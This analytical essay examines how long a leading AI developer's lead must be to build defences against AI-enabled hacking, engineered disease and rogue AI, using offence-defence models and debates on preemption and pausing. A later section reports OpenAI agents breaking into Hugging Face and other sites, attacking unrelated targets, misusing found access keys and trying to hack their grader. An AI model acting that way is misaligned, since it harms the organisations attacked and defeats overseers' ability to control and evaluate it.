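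Rushing to patch flaws can itself take systems down. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, American air traffic, several large banks, Apple, and an internal classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). AI had recently helped to uncover flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did "not come back up" after the patching that followed.

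Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the bank failures as well. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws that Mythos exposed. A director at the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams could not always test every update fully, because there were so many and attackers were quick to exploit known flaws. Shortening the tests reduces the time a system is exposed to attack but makes the patch more likely to break something. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, adds that ageing systems are particularly hard to upgrade.

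The evidence doesn't tie the whole series of failures to AI. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, found that officials and lawmakers increasingly saw rushed patching as a contributing cause, but Clayton testified that the incidents were unrelated to one another. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI had not caused the failure. The connection to AI is well supported in the NSA case, plausible for the banks, and mostly conjecture for the grounding of flights, which came from a malfunction in the aviation authority's network.

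### What followers could do by then

Anthropic alone had this level of hacking ability for about two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. No earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

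A careful competitor with such a model adds little danger and can help with the repairs. Open-weight models are more dangerous because anyone can strip out their safeguards. In the summer, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking that it had tested, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking in July, and Moonshot then deliberately limited its next model's hacking skills.

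Amazon's Ergo took about eight months to match Mythos Preview's general ability, but attackers may have to wait longer for a free model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview does. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026.

Defenders therefore had about eight months before even the general ability was free to download. Large companies repaired many flaws in that time, but open-source maintainers repaired only about one in eight of those Anthropic reported to them. Of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck could find only two that attackers had used, which it takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It may also mean that the repairs arrived in time, because most flaws enter the public catalogue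 only once a patch exists.

### Protection against engineered disease

Designing a vaccine faster does not always make it available much sooner. China published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna had settled on a vaccine design two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of more than eleven months.

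Trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Moderna's main trial enrolled about 30,000 people, and the company had to wait for some of them to catch the disease. Its first result was based on 95 infections. AI might have chosen better trial sites or shortened the paperwork, but it could not have predicted in March who would fall ill by November. It took until about the start of November 2021, nearly 22 months after the sequence came out, for half of the world's people to get at least one dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

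Timing is also less favourable here than in software, where a leader can repair a flaw before anyone attacks. Nobody can make a specific vaccine against a disease that an attacker has not yet released, so defence depends on how quickly the world could respond afterwards. A leader can use its lead to speed up that response by building spare factories, testing vaccine methods that work for many viruses and installing monitoring that would detect an outbreak early. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Even if the world reached that goal, the disease could still spread during those 100 days and the months of production that follow.

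Masks, air filters and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work against many diseases and don't require knowing which one is coming. AI adds little to most of them. Factories have to make the masks, owners have to fit the filters in their buildings, and governments have to make the checks compulsory, because an attacker would order from whichever company skipped them.

### Detecting and containing rogue AI

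A rogue AI system is one that acts against its operators' wishes, possibly after copying itself onto computers they don't control. Nobody has yet had to hunt one down at large scale. The nearest documented comparison is with skilled human intruders. In March 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence began hiding a back door in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. Up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, installed the compromised updates. The back door stayed secret for nine months, until a security company exposed it in December.

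AI can help a lot with the first step, because it can read activity records far faster than human analysts and notice unusual behaviour. But an organisation needs to keep those records and know which AI systems it is running. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. Containment also needs people with the authority to cut off a suspicious customer or shut down part of a data centre, which may require new laws. Controls built into chips would take longer still, because older chips without them stay useful for years.

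A leader can monitor its own computers within weeks, and it can ask the large cloud companies to monitor theirs. Machines outside that group are harder to monitor, including the follower's own data centres, where the dangerous system would start out. If the follower refused to cooperate, the leader might have to wait until the system attacked someone else.

### Alignment methods that followers could adopt

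The leader could also try to make the follower's system safe by sharing the methods it used to align its own. AI can speed up the research and coding, but testing is harder to speed up because a misaligned system might behave well until its makers stop watching. The follower also has to want the method, trust a rival's account of it and train a model with it. Epoch AI estimates that a typical training run takes about three months.

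The spread of an earlier method gives some idea of how long followers take to adopt a leader's methods. In January 2022 OpenAI described how training models on people's ratings of their answers had made the models better at following instructions. Almost 18 months later, in July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, whose chat version used the same approach. Companies had a commercial reason to copy this method because it made their products more pleasant to use. A method that made models safer but slower or less capable would probably spread less readily.

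Moonshot added a simpler safeguard more quickly. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 would attempt offensive hacking when asked. Three months later, ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company had removed data on hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, which may also have influenced the company.

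The case is encouraging because a follower changed its behaviour within a single release. But removing a skill is much easier than aligning a model's goals, and the company can put the skill back. Partial adoption also helps less with alignment than with software security. Repairing half of the world's important software gives attackers fewer targets, but a single powerful misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even if every other follower had adopted the leader's methods.

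### How far each lead would go

These durations give a rough idea of what a leader could finish in three months, nine months or two years. The second column contains measurements, and the other three contain judgements based on them. Those judgements assume that the leader starts with about today's level of preparation.

| Defence | Documented duration | 3-month lead | 9-month lead | 2-year lead |
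|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Two weeks for one serious flaw; 12% of reported open-source flaws repaired seven months after launch | Main products of well-staffed companies | Most of those companies' software, but little that volunteers maintain | Most software that somebody still looks after |
| Engineered disease | 11 months to authorise a vaccine; nearly 22 until half the world had one dose | Existing stockpiles and closer monitoring | More masks and filters, but few new factories | Spare factories and tested methods for a fast response |
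| Rogue AI | Nine months to expose a skilled intruder | Monitoring of the leader's own computers | Monitoring by large, cooperative cloud companies | Controls in new chips, but not in most old ones |
| Shared alignment methods | 18 months for a major rival to adopt a useful method | One simple safeguard in a willing follower's next model | A new training method at a few willing followers | Wide use, except by those who refuse |

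A three-month lead is too short to complete any of the four defences unless most of the work is already done. With nine months, the leader could probably protect itself and the largest software companies. Two years would allow real progress on all four, though engineered disease would remain a serious danger and an uncooperative follower could still reject the alignment methods. These estimates leave open whether a finished defence would hold against a determined attacker. A leader may be able to gain some months by slowing its own development.

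The same lead can therefore be long enough to prepare for one danger but too short for another. If the nearest dangerous follower could threaten only computer networks, nine months might be enough. If its system could also help design a disease, the leader would have to allow time for defences against disease, which take longer to prepare.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time defenders have between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The first developer to reach a capability usually needs enormous resources, but the cost then falls as methods and chips improve, until many others can afford it. Stopping that spread permanently would take increasingly intrusive controls, so Toner wants governments to concentrate on using the delay to make society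 more resilient.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what a society can do with the time before followers catch up. They define adaptation as reducing the harm that a given capability would cause once it has spread to a given extent. A society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For example, the threat of prosecution may deter a hacker, a patch may block the attack, and a backup lets a hospital restore its records if both fail. Backups are valuable when time is short because they help even when an attack exploits a flaw that nobody had found.

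In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AI as capable as people, rather than try to win the race to it or restrict its pace. If such preparation worked, a follower's arrival would be less frightening and the case for preemption would be weaker.

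The buffer can outlast the leader's lead, because it ends only when a capability is widely available. The danger that motivates preemption may come sooner, from the first careless project to reach that capability. OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview in 16 days, while open-weight models of similar general ability took about eight months. If OpenAI had been careless, defenders who planned on eight months would have badly overestimated their time. The buffer for hacking also seems to be shrinking, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that this leaves defenders less time to prepare.

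Sceptics reply that defenders don't use the time they are given. WannaCry supports them, because its victims had had two months to install a free patch. So does a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, which became public in December 2021. Seven months later, a US government review board warned that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2026, when officials were warning of AI-driven attacks, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity had lost much of its staff and budget. The homeland security secretary said that new technology let the agency carry out its mission anyway.

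Project Glasswing suggests that lack of capacity is at least as big a problem as neglect. Bank of America put thousands of people on repairs, and Mozilla used over 100 developers. The maintainer of radare2 was just as willing but had only evenings and weekends. A longer buffer does little for such a person without paid help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, but The Next Web reports that the fund consists of credits. Credits may pay for AI that checks findings and writes patches, though a project would still need somebody to approve the patches.

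The first round of fixes may be the hardest. The director at the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of new flaws to peak and then fall as teams fix the underlying problems. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check code before release, which should keep some new flaws from reaching users. But each stronger model has so far found flaws that earlier ones missed. When the 372 reports arrived, the radare2 maintainer had already fixed everything an OpenAI security tool had found earlier in the year.

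Defenders only have to fix the flaws that a follower's model will be able to find, and the leader's model may have found most of those months earlier. If they fix what each leading model finds before a follower's model reaches the same level, they can stay ahead even while new flaws keep appearing. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so defenders would have about half a year to check the important findings, repair the flaws and install the fixes. Mozilla has shown that a well-staffed organisation can do this for its own browser. Volunteer-run software would need several times as many repairs each month as maintainers managed in 2026, and hiring and training people to make them would use up part of the lead unless that work began beforehand.

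## How does the balance between attack and defence decide what a lead is worth?

Even defences that are ready in time may fail if attacking them takes few enough resources. The size of lead needed therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend. A leader may be safe while only slightly ahead of a dangerous follower if defence takes few resources. But if attack takes far fewer resources than defence, a follower could do enormous harm while still far weaker than the leader.

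### How much superiority is enough?

Scholars of war usually express the balance as a ratio of costs. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For AI it is more convenient to invert the ratio and define *R* as the number of dollars of defence needed to stop one dollar of attack. The dollars can stand for any resource that both sides need, such as computing power.

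Suppose that the leader has *K* times the follower's resources and that both put everything into the contest. The leader is safe as long as *K* is at least *R*, the ratio of the resources needed for defence to those needed for attack. If *K* is 100 and *R* is 50, the leader has twice the resources it needs. If *R* is 200, it has only half, and a follower with 1% of its resources can get through its defences.

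In practice the leader must also serve customers and do research, while a misaligned AI intent on attacking might use everything it had. If the leader spends only a tenth of its resources on defence, a hundredfold advantage protects it up to an *R* of ten. But governments and other careful developers would add their own resources to the defence.

A leader can lose its safety margin long before the follower catches up. Suppose *R* is 40, so the leader needs 40 times the follower's resources to defend itself, and it starts with 100 times. If the follower doubles its resources relative to the leader's every six months, the margin is gone after eight months. The leader still has 40 times the follower's resources at that point, and the follower would need another 32 months to draw level. A leader that waited for a close race before worrying would be exposed for most of those 32 months.

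To connect this to a lead in months, suppose that both projects' resources grow *g*-fold each year, with the follower *L* months behind on the same path. Then

*K* = *g*<sup>*L*/12</sup>.

With tenfold growth a year, the leader can bear the following ratios:

| Calendar lead | Leader's advantage, and highest *R* it can bear if it spends everything on defence | Highest *R* if it spends a tenth |
|---|---|---|
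| 3 months | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 12 months | 10 | 1 |
| 24 months | 100 | 10 |

Each tenfold rise in *R* requires another year of lead. A six-month lead, roughly what American laboratories have over Chinese ones, is enough only if defence costs no more than about three times as much as attack. If the leader spends only a tenth of its resources on defence, defence has to cost less than a third as much as attack. With threefold growth a year, a six-month lead would give only a 1.7-fold advantage. The lead required is sensitive to *R*, and nobody knows *R* for an attack by a powerful AI system, so the table can't show whether today's lead is adequate.

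### Why cheap attack makes states afraid

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how the balance between attack and defence affects relations between states. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, summarise its central claim as being that the easier attack is, the more states should feel threatened by one another and the more inclined they should be to attack preventively. Jervis started from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe. How serious this dilemma is depends on the balance and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

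Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on forces by spending 50 cents. If one state adds $100 million, its neighbour needs $50 million to restore its safety, the first state then needs only $25 million more, and the arms race soon ends. If offsetting each dollar takes two dollars, the next two increases are $200 million and $400 million, and the race has no natural end. States also have less time to think when attack has the advantage. They expect a war that could end before their factories respond, so they react to early and ambiguous signs of a threat.

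Jervis treated the cost of weapons separately from whether it is better to strike first with the weapons one has. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis. In 1914 Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could break through before the other side had mobilised. Their navies expected mines, submarines and coastal fortifications to defeat an attack on a harbour, so they prepared to defend. The armies were badly wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but their belief had already pushed them towards war.

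*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a greater advantage for attack doesn't always make things worse. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because peace is then cheap to maintain. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. This is a reasonable point about wars over territory, but it offers little comfort about an engineered disease or a misaligned AI, because a quick victory for either could still kill a great many people.

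Jervis's account fits the relationship between the leader's government and the follower's, since both can feel safer if defence has the advantage, but a misaligned AI may have no interest in a stable balance. The leader therefore has to consider two balances, one between itself and the follower and another between the world's defences and the system that the follower might build. If cyberattacks were easy to carry out, for instance, the follower's system would be more dangerous, but the leader and the follower could also sabotage each other more easily.

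### When both sides get stronger

A fixed ratio of attack spending to defence spending is only a first approximation. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million may not overcome $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, but doubling the spending may close the gap.

Simple models of ground invasions and software attacks share a pattern. More investment on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the attacker can exploit places the defender has not covered. Beyond some point, more investment helps the defender, who begins to cover everything.

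In their software model, a system contains *N* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender repairs all that it finds. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*,

where neither side can find more than *N*. With 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender who each find ten leave the attacker with nine it can use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, it is back to nine, and if each finds them all, it has none.

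Better AI for finding flaws raises both *A* and *D*, so progress should favour attackers until each side can find about half the flaws, and defenders after that. The turning point would come sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, since the defender would then repair more of the flaws the attacker would otherwise find. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. The best evidence they had on people, though inconclusive, suggested that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaw.

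The assumption that defenders repair everything they find is hard to square with Project Glasswing, where maintainers had repaired only 12% of the reported open-source flaws by November 2026. If defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find, the attacker can use

*A* × (1 − *rD*/*N*).

If defenders repair 12% of the flaws they find (*r* = 12%), the attacker can use 47 flaws when each side finds 50 of 100, and 88 when each side finds all 100. The later phase that favours defenders arrives only if they repair more than half of what they find, so at 12% it never does. The share repaired should rise with time, and companies with large security teams already repair far more. The same AI tool could therefore favour the defender at a large company and the attacker at a project run by volunteers.

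In the model, a leader could also use a head start to find and repair flaws before the follower starts looking. If the leader has repaired half of them, an attacker has to find two flaws on average to get one that still works. At 90% the attacker has to find ten, and at 99% a hundred. The last repairs add far more protection than the first, so a lead long enough to finish the work may be worth much more than twice a lead long enough to do half of it. But developers keep adding flaws in new code, and the leader has to repair these too.

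Defenders can't cover every kind of attack in this way. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders would later gain the advantage in missile defence, though they might against drone swarms. Defence against disease seems even less promising if it relies on vaccines for particular germs, because an attacker could choose from a vast number of possible germs. Masks and air filters avoid this problem.

More recent opinion on cyberattacks is divided. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon sees no clear winner if both sides have equally capable AI, since AI that is much better at breaking in should also be much better at finding and removing intruders. Widespread hacking might discourage war slightly, because a government could never be sure that its own weapons would work.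 But if only one side had such AI, it could disable the other's communications while protecting its own, and conventional attacks would become much easier, at least for a while. In another chapter, Miles Brundage expects AI to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and to make both cyber warfare and biological weapons much more accessible.

Fearon's distinction helps explain why the same technology can look reassuring or alarming. A lead in hacking is worth most before the follower has comparable tools. The leader can use that time to attack the follower or repair its own systems, but only the repairs will still protect it after the follower catches up.

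### Copying the attacker's strategy

If defence doesn't have to use more resources than attack, whoever holds most of the world's resources should be able to keep them. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) generalises this idea. The name comes from games such as hex, in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

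Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one to gain about as much. Suppose misaligned systems control 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the misaligned systems and able to do about as well, so people would keep roughly 99% of the influence. A leader that believed this would not need to stop every dangerous follower, as long as aligned systems held most of the resources when the follower arrived.

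The reasoning requires good alignment methods, because without them the misaligned systems could use AI that people couldn't trust to work for them. It also fails in several other cases, and the most relevant to preemption is an actor that doesn't mind mass destruction. An AI system could threaten to release a lethal disease unless people handed over their resources. People could make the same threat, but the disease would kill them and not the AI, so having 99 times as many laboratories wouldn't make their threat more credible. If the AI carried out its threat, the people's 99% share might be worth very little.

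Some strategies also work only for whoever acts first, and others may be too subtle for people to recognise or copy. In comments on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai worries that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, which a misaligned rival could exploit. Christiano replies that an aligned AI would do what its users would want after reflection, including gathering resources for them to use later. That answers part of the objection, but Christiano also worries that people might willingly give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

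Christiano proposed the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. Wei Dai points out that if it is false or too hard to make true, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising at all, or to get the world's governments to prevent it together. The dispute over preemption therefore depends partly on whether the assumption holds. It is most plausible where rivals compete for money, computing power or political support, and least plausible where a small group can destroy what a much larger one has built.

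### What if destruction becomes easy?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a world in which attack has an enormous advantage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

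Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might ban physics research or confiscate glass, but sooner or later somebody would use the secret. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He regards this as luck, because nobody knew it before doing the research.

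Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

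In such a world, a catastrophe can be likely even if few people want one. If 1,000 groups could cause one and each had a one in 1,000 chance of trying in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one group would try that year. Bostrom imagines a disease that a five-person team with moderate skills could make in a year and that could kill billions from a single release. He expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years unless governments gained much greater powers to prevent such acts.

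Fearon has a similar concern about AI, and has no doubt that if it let people everywhere design and release deadly, infectious germs, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States are a somewhat smaller worry, because they fear retaliation and would struggle to protect their own populations from an infectious weapon. Some analysts cited in Rendall and colleagues' 2026 paper also warn that AI could favour attackers by helping them invent biological weapons. These arguments give a good reason to expect *R* to be higher for disease than for well-maintained software, though they concern what AI might make possible and do not measure *R*.

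The vulnerabilities Bostrom describes can end once protection becomes affordable enough, and a lead is useful if it covers a large part of the dangerous period before then. If no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and any lead will end while the danger remains. In that case, Bostrom sees the most promise in extremely effective policing and global governance, which might include real-time surveillance everywhere. He does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

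Critics reply that very few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that better vaccines and protective equipment may arrive in time. The first point is right but only somewhat reassuring, since al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The second matters more because it bears on whether the vulnerability lasts. Surveillance would be hard to avoid if even one invention that could kill billions had no cheap remedy, though critics don't have to show that every dangerous invention has one.

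Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes two additions to Bostrom's remedies that would not require mass surveillance. Researchers could map possible technologies and how each leads to others, so that governments could identify those likely to destroy civilisation (Bostrom's "black balls") and avoid developing them. Governments could also oppose totalitarian movements, to reduce the number of people willing to cause such destruction (the "apocalyptic residual"). Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises both its followers and its victims, like Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after suffering in the Cultural Revolution. Heavy surveillance could therefore add to the apocalyptic residual.

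A leading AI project might be able to make part of such a map, because it would usually reach a dangerous capability before its followers. It could then restrict that capability or prepare a defence without publishing how the attack works. But it can give early warning only of dangers it recognises, and its own research might draw the black ball. Reducing extremism would do nothing about misaligned AI systems, whose motives come from their training.

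### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons are a special case because they make it very easy to harm a population and very hard to conquer a country that has them. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and 2% as many as China, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been nearly helpless against either without a powerful ally. Fearon argues that its weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. A gap in resources matters little if the weaker side can destroy a few of the stronger side's cities.

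Superintelligence could change this if it let a leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they launched, or intercept everything that survived. Rendall and colleagues cite several analysts who worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence. A leader with that ability could threaten a nuclear-armed follower without much fear of retaliation, so its lead would be much more likely to amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

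Fearon considers this unlikely because the weaker side has so many countermeasures. It can counter better sensors by using decoys or moving missile submarines into large lakes, where an enemy's submarine hunters can't follow. It can counter hacking by disconnecting its nuclear control systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Its commanders can also flip a coin to choose where to attack from, which no intelligence can predict without information about the coin. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons the weaker side had hidden in the attacker's cities or on the seabed near its ports. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

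The attacker also can't rehearse a disarming strike, which would need thousands of steps to work on the same day in conditions nobody had tested. If the strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, all of them would work only 37% of the time. At 99.99%, there would still be about a one in ten chance of at least one failure. Backups could make some failures harmless, but a single surviving submarine might destroy several cities. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the strike's chances of success.

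A sceptic can always imagine a more powerful system, such as one that brainwashes the officers in charge of the nuclear weapons. Fearon concedes there might be no defence against that. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon had already argued that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is little policy left to discuss. Racing to build it would make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

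The argument is strong against a sudden, confident first strike, but countermeasures take time. A follower can disconnect a computer quickly, but hiding weapons abroad or building new submarines might take years. A leader whose abilities improved very quickly and in secret might have an advantage until the follower adapted. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against unchanged forces, but he expects the threatened state to respond. He thinks a deliberate attack would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

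So a long AI lead probably doesn't make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed follower, and a follower with secure nuclear forces has less reason to panic about falling behind. But the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a misaligned AI that has no cities to lose. Fearon takes no position on the threat from AI systems with aims of their own, so his argument for calm among nuclear powers can't settle whether the world could survive such a system.

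### Short and long leads compared

The value of extra months depends heavily on which side has the advantage:

| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has a strong advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Short lead** | May be enough. The leader can protect itself without stopping its followers, provided that it puts the defences in place in time. | The leader is exposed almost immediately. It can't afford adequate defences, and it may be too weak to stop its followers safely. |
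| **Long lead** | More than enough. The leader can slow down, test its systems or share its defences. | The danger comes later but still comes, unless the leader finds a cheaper defence or the world agrees on lasting controls. |

Preemption is least useful where defence has the advantage (the left-hand column). If a dollar of defence stops several dollars of attack, a leader does better to spend on defence than to risk a war. Once its lead is long enough to build those defences, a longer one adds little safety.

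Preemption looks most necessary in the right-hand column, but it is least likely to be enough there. Stopping the nearest follower leaves the next one free to continue, and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. If the number of projects able to build a dangerous system doubled every year, a leader that had to stop one project now would have to stop 32 in five years. It would eventually need to monitor everyone with enough computing power, which is close to the global policing that Bostrom describes. A single strike might give the leader time to set up that monitoring or to search for better defences, but it would not remove the need for them.

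The length of the lead matters most between these extremes. If *R* is ten and resources grow tenfold a year, a leader that puts all its resources into defence is exposed with an 11-month lead and safe with a 13-month one. A modest delay to the follower could decide the outcome, but so could a modest fall in *R*. If the leader's research halved the resources needed for defence, the lead it needed would fall from 12 months to about eight and a half, without anyone stopping the follower.

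A leader will probably face several of these situations at once. Large companies' software may already be close to the left-hand column, because these companies can fix most of the flaws they find. Engineered disease is probably further to the right, at least until the world has better protection against a wide range of germs.

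## How much of a lead can be spent on caution?

A leader can also use its lead to slow down and make its own systems safer. The case for preemption assumes that the leader's AI does what its makers intend, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI attacked organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### What a pause costs

Suppose a follower needs nine months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader stops improving its models for six months while the follower carries on, the follower will be three months behind.

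With the pause, the follower still reaches that level in month nine, and defenders can keep repairing software until then. But the pause cuts the leader's advantage at that point from nine months of further progress to three. That is a serious loss for a leader that plans to outspend an attacker or stop the follower by force, and a smaller one for a leader that mainly needs time for defence.

The follower may slow down too if it depended on the leader's progress. Let *F* be the forward gap, *P* the length of the pause, and *u* the share of the follower's progress that stops when the leader's does. After the pause the follower still needs

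*F* − (1 − *u*)*P*

months of work at its ordinary pace. With a nine-month gap and a six-month pause, the leader keeps three months if *u* is zero, five if it is a third, and six if it is a half.

A leading project can slow down instead of stopping. A year at half speed delays its work as much as a six-month pause, but the lead shrinks more gradually, so the project has more time to reconsider.

Saving the lead for later is risky. If research sped up tenfold everywhere, a nine-month forward gap would shrink to about four weeks, and a leader that had planned a six-month pause for the most dangerous period could no longer pause that long without losing its lead.

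### What the time is for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to see little point in slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

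Two things changed his mind. The first was that, since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up work on its own successors, and that work might outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

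*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other failures from the same period. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, collected US census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That forecast is a personal judgement about a competitor's product, although Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. The argument for caution doesn't depend on the exact date, because the incident already showed that a leading American laboratory could lose control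 of its agents.

The September essay proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety work and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

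By November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, including a limit on how quickly companies may use AI to improve AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), it also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

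These measures would use up much less time than their names suggest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
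| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

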